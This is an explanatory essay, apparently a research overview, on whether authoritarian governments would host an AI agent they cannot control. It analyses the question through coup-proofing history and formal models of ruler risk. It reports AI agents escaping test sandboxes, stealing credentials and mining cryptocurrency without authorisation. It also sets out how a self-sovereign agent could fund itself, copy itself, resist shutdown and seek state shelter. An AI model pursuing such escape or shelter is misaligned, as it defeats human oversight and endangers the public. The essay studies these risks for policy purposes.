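# Would authoritarian governments host an AI they cannot control?

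## What it would mean for a state to host an AI it does not control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or moving money, rather than only producing text. An uncontrolled AI system is an AI agent that no person or organisation can reliably direct, correct or shut down. A host is a state that knowingly gives such a system computers, power or protection. No government was known to have become a host by December 2026. People disagree about whether an authoritarian government, meaning one whose leaders cannot be voted out in free elections, would agree to host one. The answer depends at least as much on how such rulers stay in power as on what the AI could do for them.

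The word "knowingly" excludes a government if an agent has rented its data centres under a false name or broken into them unnoticed. It is less clear whether the word also excludes a ruler who supplies the computers on purpose but wrongly believes that the system is obedient.

Control also comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and persistence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases in which it would be impossible. A host could easily face the first situation. A government that houses an AI system in its own data centre can always cut the electricity, but that helps much less if copies of the system also run abroad, or if the army and the treasury have come to rely on the system so heavily that nobody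 dares to shut it down.

### What the system would need and what it could offer

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Running it takes compute (chips and data centres) and electricity, which cost money. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional treats this cost as the one intrinsic limit on how far AI agents could multiply, since most other software costs almost nothing to copy and run.

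An escaped AI might never need to approach a ruler if it could get money, computing power and human help elsewhere. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent would buy computing power, copy itself and perhaps keep running after its operator had lost interest or disappeared. It could earn money from online piecework, though Hyperdimensional forecasts that competition among agents would push the pay down to subsistence and that crime would often pay better. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) mentions theft from poorly secured banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and suggests that an agent could also hire people.

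Protection is harder to buy, because cloud companies can close accounts, courts can freeze assets, and a government that saw the system as a serious threat could go much further. Michael Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, has explored three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and AI tools built for the purpose. A friendly state with an army would make all three harder to use. An electromagnetic attack on the state's data centres would be an act of war, and a system with its own guarded machines and power supply could keep running through an internet shutdown, though with less reach.

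Legal shelter is a milder form of the same service. *The Fugitive Model* compares it to corporate personhood, which states granted because it helped organise economic life. If a friendly jurisdiction gave an AI system a similar status, a foreign attempt to delete the system would become a diplomatic incident. The essay adds that no state has yet moved toward this.

In return, the system could offer skills that the state lacks, most obviously hacking. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report on AI agents that can run cyber operations by themselves, warns that advanced offensive capabilities could spread to criminal groups and to states with fewer resources. The system could also help with weapons research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines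 to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The paper also discusses AI as a tool for propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance, which a ruler worried about unrest might value more than any weapon. Money stolen by the system would appeal to a government under sanctions.

But an AI system under human control could also provide these services. The altered medicine-design program, for example, followed its users' instructions. A ruler who can build, buy or steal an obedient model of similar ability has little reason to bargain with a disobedient one, so the offer is most tempting to a government that cannot otherwise get a model close to the most advanced ones.

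The bargain also creates a risk that an obedient model would not, because the host could face retaliation for attacks it had neither ordered nor known about. Panda points out that a government under cyberattack in a crisis might believe, without firm proof, that its adversary controlled the AI system responsible. Hosting the AI would make that belief far more plausible.

### Where the idea was stated

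Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that a rogue AI might offer weapons technology to countries that lag behind. They wrote their overview for a wide audience and used many illustrative scenarios, so this suggestion is a conjecture about what an AI system could do and is not based on a study of how governments respond to such offers. It fits their broader argument that competition could push nations to deploy unsafe AI systems or cede control to them, and that some actors may accept a risk of human extinction to avoid their own defeat.

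In autumn 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed the wider subject of self-sustaining agents in *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a light-hearted blog summary written by an AI agent, the report's main distinction is between "persistent" and "sovereign" agents. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that has an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely.

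An agent is minimally sovereign if it can keep its model and compute running and change its own goals. A more fully sovereign agent can also acquire resources, spread in a distributed population, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The CNAS paper predicts that agents will soon cross the minimal threshold, if they have not already.

Hermes's summary does not mention governments as protectors of such agents, but a host government could supply two things on the list of abilities: compute and much of the resistance to shutdown. An agent too weak to secure either for itself might then do quite well. Hosting would also weaken the remedies that Hermes reports, because none of them binds a foreign ruler who wants the agent to stay. The CNAS paper recommends that AI companies test for sovereign agents, that lawmakers require incident reports, and that the US Congress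 make those who release such agents liable for the harm.

### How far events have gone

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. Less than a week later, according to Interruptrr's *when ai escapes*, OpenAI took responsibility and blamed an agent that had gone rogue during testing. Hyperdimensional's account instead describes several agents, which exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal test environment, got onto the open internet and entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. The week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which agents had left a secure test environment and gained access to three companies.

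In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) interprets the Hugging Face case as evidence of deep flaws in the security of leading AI companies and in government oversight of them. It is just as important to the question of hosts that the agents did not copy their weights out of OpenAI's data centres or look for other compute. The model ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so someone could have unplugged them as a last resort. Hyperdimensional therefore classes the agents as rogue but not sovereign.

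The agents may have shown this restraint because they could not have set themselves up elsewhere, or because nothing in their task gave them a reason to try. In the second case, the incident is weak evidence about what a system with a longer-term goal would do. Hyperdimensional leans towards the second explanation and suggests that the best current systems may already have the necessary abilities. The incident cannot settle the matter, but the agents did demonstrate some of the skills that an escape would require, including getting out of a closed environment and stealing credentials. The incident includes no example of an agent seeking a protector, or of a government responding to such a request.

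### Three routes to a host

An uncontrolled system could come into a ruler's hands by at least three routes, and the ruler would probably not judge them alike.

A foreign system could ask for shelter. This is the hardest route for the AI, which would have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre, survive somewhere in the meantime, contact officials and persuade them that its offer was real. It also gives the ruler the clearest choice, because the system is plainly outside his control from the first day and he has time to refuse. His security service will want to know whether a hostile intelligence agency sent the system.

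A stolen model could prove uncontrollable. Hendrycks and colleagues count theft by malicious actors among the ways AI companies might lose control of their models. A ruler's agents might copy a foreign model's weights to get an obedient tool, but they would not get the developer's staff or monitoring equipment. If the model then began to evade correction, the state would already have paid for the operation, and several ministries might be using the results. The state would be hosting an AI it does not control without ever having decided to, and would have to decide whether to switch off something useful.

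A home-grown system could escape its developers' control, and something like this has happened in China on a small scale. An AI agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated research team began mining cryptocurrency without authorisation during its training and set off security alarms, according to PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), drawing on reporting by the news outlet Axios. The researchers said that the behaviour emerged without instruction and outside the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent. Hermes mentions reported escapes at Alibaba, at Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, and at American firms. Mining cryptocurrency earns money from computing power, so the episode involves one of the abilities in the CNAS list, although nothing suggests that the agent was trying to sustain itself.

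If a dictatorship loses control of an AI it built itself, the engineers and officials responsible may keep quiet for fear of punishment, so the ruler could be among the last to learn of it. The state becomes a host in the sense used here only if he finds out and lets the system run.

### How authoritarian rulers hold power

An authoritarian ruler has to guard against both a public uprising and removal by the people around him. He manages the public with censorship, surveillance and police, and often with some prosperity. Insiders are harder to manage because he needs them. Generals, ministers and intelligence chiefs have the weapons and information needed to seize power, and in the decades after 1945 coups brought down many more dictators than popular uprisings did.

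Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the measures a ruler takes to stop the army or the security services from seizing power. He can set up rival forces that watch one another, rotate commanders before they build a following, or give sensitive posts to relatives. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a regular army, a Republican Guard to balance the army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect the regime against both. Such measures make the military much less efficient, but rulers accept this because a force strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to remove them. Scholars have modelled this problem in some detail for human subordinates.

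The methods authoritarian rulers use to control powerful subordinates would be hard to apply to such an AI system. A ruler can post a general to a distant province, keep his family within reach or put him on trial, but it is unclear what the equivalents would be for a software agent with copies in several countries. However, an AI system has no clan, regiment or party faction behind it, which may appeal to a ruler who fears his generals.

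Authoritarian regimes also differ in who makes the decision. A widely used classification introduced by the political scientist Barbara Geddes distinguishes regimes by who controls policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, one leader makes the decisions, and no party or army can overrule him. In a party regime, such as Vietnam's, an organisation with its own committees and rules of succession backs the leader. In a military regime, such as the junta that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983, senior officers govern as a group. Many regimes are mixtures. North Korea has a ruling party and a large army, but the Kim family dominates both. Specialists disagree about how far China has moved from party rule towards personal rule under Xi Jinping.

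A personalist leader could accept an AI system's offer in an afternoon, with nobody able to stop him, and could reject it just as quickly. A party leadership would have to persuade more people, and more rivals would wonder which of them the system would end up serving. In a junta, whichever military branch had the data centre would alarm the others.

### The question and the evidence

The question is whether an authoritarian ruler who understood that nobody controlled an AI system would still give it computers, electricity or protection, and under what circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Even if most authoritarian governments refused, an escaped system might still find a host, provided that the one willing state had enough chips and electricity to make the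 move worthwhile.

All the evidence is indirect. No ruler is known to have received such an offer, and a government that did become a host would have strong reasons to hide it. Public statements help little, since a ruler who condemns uncontrolled AI in general may make an exception for a system that serves him. Researchers therefore have to reason from the rules these governments write for AI, their treatment of earlier technologies that threatened their control of information, and their dealings with armed and criminal groups that they only partly command. Each comparison is imperfect, since a militia leader has a body and a bank account, and earlier technologies such as the printing press could not make offers to rulers.

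## The case that rulers who live by control would refuse

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, has put the case for refusal most directly. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argued that the last thing a dictator would want is to create something more powerful than himself that he cannot control. No Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, Harari points out, but their own subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership, for example, removed him in 1964. An autocrat who gives AI systems too much power could likewise become their puppet.

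Harari does not expect dictators to avoid AI. He thinks it could help a centralised state process information that overwhelmed Soviet officials, and he describes how Iran uses facial recognition to catch women who drive without a hijab. On this account, a ruler wants AI to be capable and under his command, like a secret police force. Harari also thinks an AI could easily manipulate a lone, paranoid ruler, but that is a separate problem from whether the ruler would knowingly host one.

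Rulers already employ dangerous people and have ways to protect themselves from them. If those methods also worked on an uncontrolled AI system, a ruler could treat it as one more risky servant. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Nexus*, Harari argues that they would not work, because software is immune to fear and punishment. He is broadly right, though some of the methods fail much more completely than others.

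### Threats, bribes and spies

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stopped their armies from overthrowing them. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. The coups stopped after Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970. The methods these rulers used show what a ruler can do to a powerful subordinate.

Fear is the most basic of these tools, but it might not work on software, according to the legal scholar Scott Veitch. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) uses "a-legality" to mean a kind of power that courts cannot class as legal or illegal, because the law's usual categories do not fit whatever is exercising it. Authoritarian police are good at following a suspect, collecting evidence and bringing a charge of treason. An AI agent could undermine the regime, but it has no body to jail, it can move, change or multiply very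 quickly, and nobody could frighten it into a confession. Veitch adds that encouragement would fail too, because strong states rely on loyalty to the nation or the party, which an AI agent can only simulate.

Veitch argues from legal theory without testing any AI systems, and the claim that threats cannot influence them looks too strong. A sovereign agent in CNAS's sense pursues its own survival, so a ruler who could delete it could threaten it. The threat could work even if the agent felt no fear, as long as it planned ahead and counted deletion as a bad outcome. But the threat is empty if the ruler does not hold every copy.

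Family ties are harder to replace. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, married into the families of defeated opponents, which helped him keep watch on them, and Saddam Hussein married two of his daughters to important officials. A general whose children live in the capital has to think about them before he joins a plot. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be a copy of the system locked in a vault, but the system might not value that copy, and it could do without the copy if others were running elsewhere.

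Bribery is the method of control that would transfer best to an AI system. The Saudi monarchy subsidises loyal tribes through its National Guard, and Asad's Syria, which had less money, let security officials profit from smuggling. In both cases, the ruler gives something that only he can give and can take it back. A government could likewise ration the compute and electricity that an AI system needs. But a villa does little to help a general seize power, whereas more chips would make an AI system more dangerous to the ruler by letting it run more copies of itself and do more work at once.

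Rotating commanders separates them from the soldiers who would follow them. In 1984, Asad's brother Rifaat sent his troops into Damascus and then backed down. Asad put him and other senior officers on a flight to Moscow and decided later when they could come home. Rifaat went on to exile in Geneva. An AI on the ruler's own machines is in one respect easier to move than a general, since technicians can erase its stored memory and restart it in another ministry. But this only helps if the AI keeps no access to the systems it used before. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stole credentials, and an AI that had done the same in the defence ministry might still be able to use them after the transfer.

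Rulers also set agencies to watch one another. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support, because he ran the only security service. The regime then created more agencies and gave them overlapping duties. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa, describe rival forces as a way to make it harder for plotters to coordinate. A ruler could use a second AI system to watch the first, but two copies of one model may reach the same conclusion without communicating. The ruler would therefore need a different model of similar ability, and a government that already had one would have little need for the fugitive AI.

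Informers work because a coup needs many people. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 staff, enough to place agents in every formation and at every level of the army. Quinlivan explains that each additional unit the plotters need means more messages and a greater chance of discovery. An AI system could prepare a betrayal without recruiting anybody. But engineers can record everything the system writes on machines they supervise, which is a closer watch than any informer can keep on a general. The ruler then depends on the engineers to understand the record and report it honestly, so he has to watch them too.

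A ruler's last resort is a purge, such as the massive one Saddam carried out the month after he became president in 1979. Purges work because killing officers removes them permanently. Deleting an AI system is just as final only if no other copy exists; otherwise, the deletion reveals the ruler's intentions to the surviving copies.

Quinlivan also describes how complicity bound Iraq's security men to the regime. They had committed so many crimes for it that they could not change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison that 300 secret policemen and guards were defending, none of the defenders survived. Something similar might tie an escaped AI to its host if other governments were hunting it and it had nowhere else to go, but it would no longer depend on that host if a second ruler were willing to take it in.

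### Why vulnerable rulers pick weak advisers

Even a ruler who can use all these tools on his subordinates has reason to avoid the ablest ones, because they could betray him and weaker ones are safer. Political economists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of it in autocracies, in their paper *Dictators and Their Viziers* (a vizier is a sultan's chief minister).

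In outline, the ruler first chooses an adviser, knowing how able each candidate is. A plotter then seeks the adviser's help. Only some plotters are strong enough to win, so the adviser must judge whether this one is before he decides whether to join. If he joins and the plot fails, the ruler punishes him.

An able adviser is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones, so he can recognise when treason would succeed. That makes him dangerous even if he is no greedier or less honest than anyone else. A poor judge of the situation stays loyal for fear of getting it wrong. The ruler can foresee this and appoints a mediocrity, especially if the ruler's own position is weak. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column in The Moscow Times, one of the two economists called the model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

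Suppose, using invented numbers, that one plotter will approach the adviser, with a 30% chance that the plotter is strong. The plot succeeds if the plotter is strong and the adviser joins, and fails otherwise. The adviser's payoff is 10 for joining a successful plot, −10 for joining a failed one, and 0 for staying loyal.

A mediocre adviser cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones. For him, joining is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so he stays loyal and the ruler is safe. An able adviser judges the plotter correctly nine times in ten. He judges the plotter to be strong in 34% of cases (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and he is right in 79% of those (0.27 ÷ 0.34). Joining is then worth about 5.9, so he joins. The ruler falls when the plotter is strong and the adviser recognises it, which happens 27% of the time.

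Now suppose that the ruler gets 100 with the mediocre adviser, 130 with the able one, and nothing if he is deposed. The able adviser is worth 0.73 × 130, or about 95, so the ruler prefers the mediocre one. He would choose the able adviser only if that adviser could deliver more than about 137.

The adviser could instead be an AI system with copies beyond the ruler's reach. If the system gains as much as a human would from a successful plot, but loses nothing from a failed one because the ruler cannot punish it, its expected gain from joining is at least 0.3 × 10 = 3, even if it cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones. It therefore joins every time, and the ruler falls in 30% of cases.

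| Adviser | When the adviser joins a plot | Ruler's chance of falling | Yield if the ruler survives | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre human | Never | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Able human | When the plotter looks strong | 27% | 130 | 95 |
| AI beyond punishment | Always | 30% | 130 | 91 |

The ruler is only slightly more likely to fall with an AI system than with an able human servant, but he can no longer protect himself by choosing a less able one. That protects him with humans only because a less able servant fears being punished for a mistake. Without that punishment, a weak AI system would join the plot as readily as a strong one, though it might contribute less.

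Later work makes the comparison worse for the AI. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, and the dictator prefers incompetent ones because an able minister can hope for a job under the next government. A system that could run in another country's data centres would have better prospects than any minister. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a theory in which the agent can try to take the ruler's place itself instead of waiting for a plotter to approach it.

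The argument could fail if the AI were capable enough. In the illustration, a ruler who cared only about the yield would accept a 30% risk for an AI that raised it above about 143, and a very capable system might offer far more than that. The case for refusal therefore depends on the ruler valuing his own survival well above his government's performance. Many rulers do, because deposed dictators often end up dead or in prison. If the ruler also counts losing power as a loss of 500, the AI must yield about 357 before he prefers it to the mediocrity.

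In a newer model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, which leads him to value loyalty more and competence less. By that logic, the most brutal regimes would be among the hardest to persuade to host an AI they cannot control, even though they otherwise seem the most likely to want a dangerous one.

### What rulers have given up for control

Authoritarian armies have faced this trade-off in practice. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria, according to Quinlivan, gave its own to the Republican Guard and to two divisions held back from the opening assault, one of them the army's "anti-coup" division. The Syrian troops who had surprise and a rehearsed plan therefore attacked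 with older equipment. The T-62s joined the fighting later and in worse conditions, and the Republican Guard seems to have lost much of its T-62 force in one attack on the third day.

Control can also leave a ruler with less information. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. The Saudi air force has commonly restricted fuel for training flights, which limits how far its pilots can fly.

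The most systematic study of how guarding against coups weakens an army is Talmadge (2011), *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the doctoral thesis behind Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army*. It covers promotions, training, command and the flow of information. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty and may deliberately pass over good fighters. He restricts training, keeps decisions in his own hands and stops officers from talking to one another. Each measure makes a plot harder to organise, but also makes it harder to fight a war, which depends on trained units whose commanders can coordinate and act on their own initiative.

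Talmadge compared states that were alike in most other respects. North and South Vietnam had similar populations and levels of development, and neither was a democracy. South Vietnam also received enormous American aid. Its officers killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963, and five more coups followed within two years. *Understanding the Failure of the US Security Transfer during the Vietnam War* describes how a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, responded by appointing political loyalists. His army generally fought badly. The exception was the 1st Division, where the leadership interfered in less harmful ways. Talmadge found that it performed about as well as North Vietnamese units in the war's major battles. The division came from the same state and society as the rest of the army and fought in the same war, so its record is good evidence that the ruler's methods caused the army's poor performance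 elsewhere.

The other comparison is between Iraq and Iran. War on the Rocks, discussing the book, describes Iraq in 1980 as a state with serious internal security problems and few serious external threats, which had organised its army to prevent a coup. Iraq had stronger allies and better weapons, while Iran was richer and had three times as many people. Both governments interfered in ways that wasted these advantages, and their war was a bloody stalemate for most of its first six years.

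North Vietnam makes it harder to generalize about authoritarian governments. Its leaders interfered in their army as much as South Vietnam's did in theirs, but to make it fight better. Talmadge argues that regimes do this when they face no serious coup threat and have ambitious aims abroad. If the pattern carries over to AI, rulers who fear their own officers would be the most likely to refuse a system they cannot control. A secure party leadership with ambitions abroad would be harder to predict.

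Rulers accept these drawbacks even though coup-proofing does not make them completely safe. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives a ruler more time but leaves the general risk of a coup high. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that it can also encourage rebellion, because a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send his best units away to fight rebels. The regimes in both republics Quinlivan studied eventually fell, though not to coups. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024 after his army collapsed.

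But all of these rulers kept an army, even as they divided and weakened it. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) shows that Saddam loosened his control over his army when his view of the threats around him changed. The military evidence supports a narrower prediction than Harari's. A ruler would want to weaken a powerful AI system before using it, and would refuse it if he could not weaken it or if weakening it made it useless.

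### A servant without troops

The obvious reply to all this is that an AI system has no following of its own and runs on the host's electricity. Rulers have often liked servants with no local roots. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought foreign slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because such men had no kin in the country to favour. (The Mamluks took the throne for themselves in 1250.)

The reply is sound under strict conditions. The ruler must hold the only copy of the weights, at a site disconnected from all outside networks. People must carry questions in and answers out, and guards under his command must control the power supply. His threat to switch the system off is then real, and most of Veitch's difficulties disappear. The system could still give bad advice on purpose, but it would hardly count as uncontrolled, since somebody could reliably shut it down.

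Keeping the system off networks would make it safer for the ruler but less useful, a trade-off also seen in the armies Talmadge describes. The system could not break into foreign banks or ministries, and hacking is among the main things that an escaped AI could offer. It could still design a weapon or draft a plan, but the staff would have to check the work, and a state that lacks advanced AI probably lacks people who can check it well.

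The ruler may also be unable to confirm that his copy is the only one. If engineers in his own country built the system, he can question them and search their machines. A stolen model is a harder case because the original developer still has the weights, but that copy has not escaped, and the ruler mainly has to keep his own from escaping. A system that arrives from abroad asking for shelter has already shown that it can move between computers. It could promise that it had left no copies behind, but the ruler could not check.

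If the system has copies abroad, cutting the power would shut down only one site. The other copies could publish what they had learned about the regime or offer their services to its enemies.

The reply also fails if the system runs military networks, even if no copy exists anywhere else. Switching it off might blind the air defences or cut the ruler off from his troops. A coup also doesn't necessarily need a large force. Quinlivan quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. An AI system that carried the army's orders would already be inside such a part.

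Even so, the AI could not easily take power alone. According to Luttwak, a successful coup also needs the rest of the government and the population to accept the new rulers quickly. Few officers would obey a computer program, but an ambitious general could lead the coup in public while the AI delayed or forged the ruler's messages. Rulers keep a second army near the capital to stop such a general, but it would be of little use if its orders travelled over the network that the AI controlled.

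## The case that short-term advantage would win

The case for acceptance is that a ruler values control because it keeps him in power, so he will give some of it up when something else threatens him more. Saddam Hussein, for example, distrusted his army but never disbanded it, because he had enemies that only an army could fight. A ruler who expects his generals to remove him within the year is in danger whatever he decides, so an uncontrolled AI system might look like the smaller danger to him, even if Harari is right about what dictators fear most in general.

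### When the bargain would pay

Three yearly probabilities describe the trade. Let q be the chance that the ruler loses power without the AI, p the chance that human rivals remove him even though he has it, and r the chance that the AI itself takes over. Suppose that he minds only losing power and does not care who takes it from him. If the risks are small enough to add together, he accepts when

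p + r < q.

He will tolerate a takeover risk, r, only if it is smaller than q − p, the amount by which the AI reduces the danger from people. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this limit depends on his starting position.

| Ruler | q | p | r | p + r | Largest r he would tolerate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 15% | 5% | 8% | 13% | 10% | Accepts |
| Secure | 3% | 2% | 8% | 10% | 1% | Refuses |

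The AI is equally dangerous in both rows. The secure ruler refuses to host it because he has little to gain. Even a system that removed every human threat to him could lower his risk by at most three percentage points.

The threatened ruler in the table, with a 15% yearly risk of losing office, is slightly safer than a typical leader of a military regime. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz), which presents data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, reports that 16% to 20% of military regime leaders lose office in a given year, compared with about 5% of ruling monarchs.

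This result seems to contradict Egorov and Sonin's model, in which weak rulers choose mediocre advisers because an able one can judge when betrayal would benefit him. An AI that was good at assessing the ruler's enemies could probably judge that too. The calculation includes this danger, since p would rise if the AI helped a human plotter, and a seizure of power by the AI itself would count towards r. The threatened ruler accepts the AI only because of the table's assumption that it removes more danger than it adds.

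The threatened ruler has a margin of only two points. If the true value of r is 12%, his total risk is 17%, and accepting has made him less safe. He has no record of earlier hosts from which to estimate r. If several rulers received the same offer, those who most underestimated the danger would be the most likely to accept, so the first host would probably be one whose estimate of r was too low.

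The risk may also grow as the system learns how the state works and takes over more of its business. Suppose that r is 2% in the first year and rises by three points each year, while p stays at 5% and q at 15%. The ruler is safer with the AI for three years and less safe from the fourth. His chance of still being in power is about 50% with the AI and 44% without it after five years, and about 10% with it and 20% without it after ten. He would therefore accept the AI if he were planning five years ahead, but not if he were planning ten years ahead. In one of the datasets that Geddes and her co-authors use, dictators lose office after about seven years on average, so a short horizon would be realistic. He would do best to use the system for three years and then switch it off, but he may be unable to switch off a system he does not control.

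Finally, r counts only the danger to the ruler. Suppose that 7.5 of the 8 points are the risk of a disaster in other countries that would leave him in office, and only half a point is a risk to his own position. The secure ruler's total is then 2.5%, which is below 3%, so he accepts as well, even though the danger to the world is as large as before. He would count some of the foreign risk if he expected other governments to bomb his data centres in response.

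### What a ruler loses with his office

Losing power is much worse for some rulers than for others. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of leaders in personalist regimes go into exile, go to prison or die after their removal, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. A party leader's successors are often his old allies, whereas a personalist ruler rarely leaves behind a party or a professional army that could protect him.

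A dictator's fate after losing power also depends on what kind of government comes next. When one dictatorship replaces another, 27% of the fallen leaders escape punishment or die naturally, compared with 60% when a democracy follows. For personalist rulers, democracy raises that share only from 16% to 36%.

These figures allow a stricter version of the calculation. Suppose the threatened ruler cares about his own fate rather than the office, and assumes an AI takeover would certainly end badly for him. The AI still reduces the danger from human rivals by ten percentage points, but if he is a personalist ruler, only 69% of that danger would have led to punishment, so he would tolerate a takeover risk of up to 6.9%. A party leader facing the same threats would tolerate 3.7%. Both would now refuse an AI with a takeover risk (r) of 8%. A ruler who thought the AI might keep him on as a comfortable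 figurehead would tolerate more.

The data therefore suggest that personalist rulers are more likely than party leaders to host an AI, but they do not show that fear of punishment makes a ruler accept one. The effect of that fear depends on whether he thinks an AI would treat him worse than his human enemies would.

Exile may give him a third option. Geddes and her co-authors count it as a punishment, but it can be comfortable. Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow in 2024, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) summarises a newspaper investigation that found him enjoying fine restaurants, luxury shops and video games. Some dictators negotiate their departure. In *Dealing with Dictators* (2014), Albertus and Menaldo studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who left behind a constitution of their own making were less likely to face severe punishment.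 A ruler with a safe exit has less reason to gamble on an AI. But personalist rulers seldom negotiate one, because force plays a part in more than 80% of cases when their regimes fall.

### Gambling for resurrection

A ruler who expects to lose power may take a bad risk rather than make a sensible retreat, which political scientists call "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the term to a leader who continues a losing war because he would lose office if he ended it. The people who can remove him know less than he does about whether the war was reasonable, so they judge him by how it turns out. Judging him this way discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting.

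An example shows why the bet attracts him. Suppose a leader stays in office only if a war ends with a score of at least 50 out of 100, and the war is heading for 40. A new strategy would produce either 10 or 70, with equal probability. The country gains nothing on average, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises from zero to one half. He would even take a strategy that was equally likely to produce 0 or 60, although its average is 30. If the war were heading for 60, he would already be safe, and a gamble between 30 and 90 would only endanger him.

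*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a leader who needs the support of more than half of a group that can remove him. Each member's support depends on the result of the conflict. The leader prefers risk when the expected result is poor, because a small improvement could save him, and avoids risk when the expected result is good. The model produces this pattern without assuming that he is reckless by temperament or knows more than the people who judge him.

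One example is Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916 its leaders doubted that they could win on land. They had refused political reform at home and feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. On 9 January 1917 they approved unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States entered in April, and the Kaiser lost his throne in November 1918. Britain's leaders did not need such a gamble because they were more willing to reward their people for the war by extending the vote.

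A ruler in a similar position could turn to an uncontrolled AI system as Germany turned to its submarines. The German case shows that a whole leadership, not just a lone dictator, may knowingly accept a large new danger after long discussion to avoid an expected defeat. But the submarines obeyed orders, and the danger came from the enemy's response to them. A government hosting an uncontrolled AI would also have to fear the AI itself.

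Timing also limits the argument. The rebels who overthrew Assad took Damascus less than two weeks after they began their offensive. A ruler in that position might agree to almost anything, but he could hardly connect an unfamiliar system to his army and police in time for it to help. The argument is strongest for a ruler who expects to lose power in a year or two and still has a working government.

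### Would a strong protector stay loyal?

The size of r depends on what the AI would gain by turning on its host. Rulers have the same problem with any army strong enough to protect them. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually conclude that outside threats make coups more likely because they force the ruler to build a stronger army.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, however, that a grave threat can make a general more loyal, because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. If a rebel army is approaching the capital, he has to defeat the ruler's guards and then the rebels before he can enjoy his new position.

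In their model, the ruler appoints a general and gives him resources. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards faces the outside threat. Ruling is worth 1 to the general and his present position is worth b. Defeat by the ruler or by the enemy leaves him with nothing, and attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. If his army has strength S, the ruler's guards have strength 1 and the enemy has strength T, he beats the guards with probability S/(S + 1) and the enemy with probability S/(S + T). He rebels if

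S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c > b × S/(S + T).

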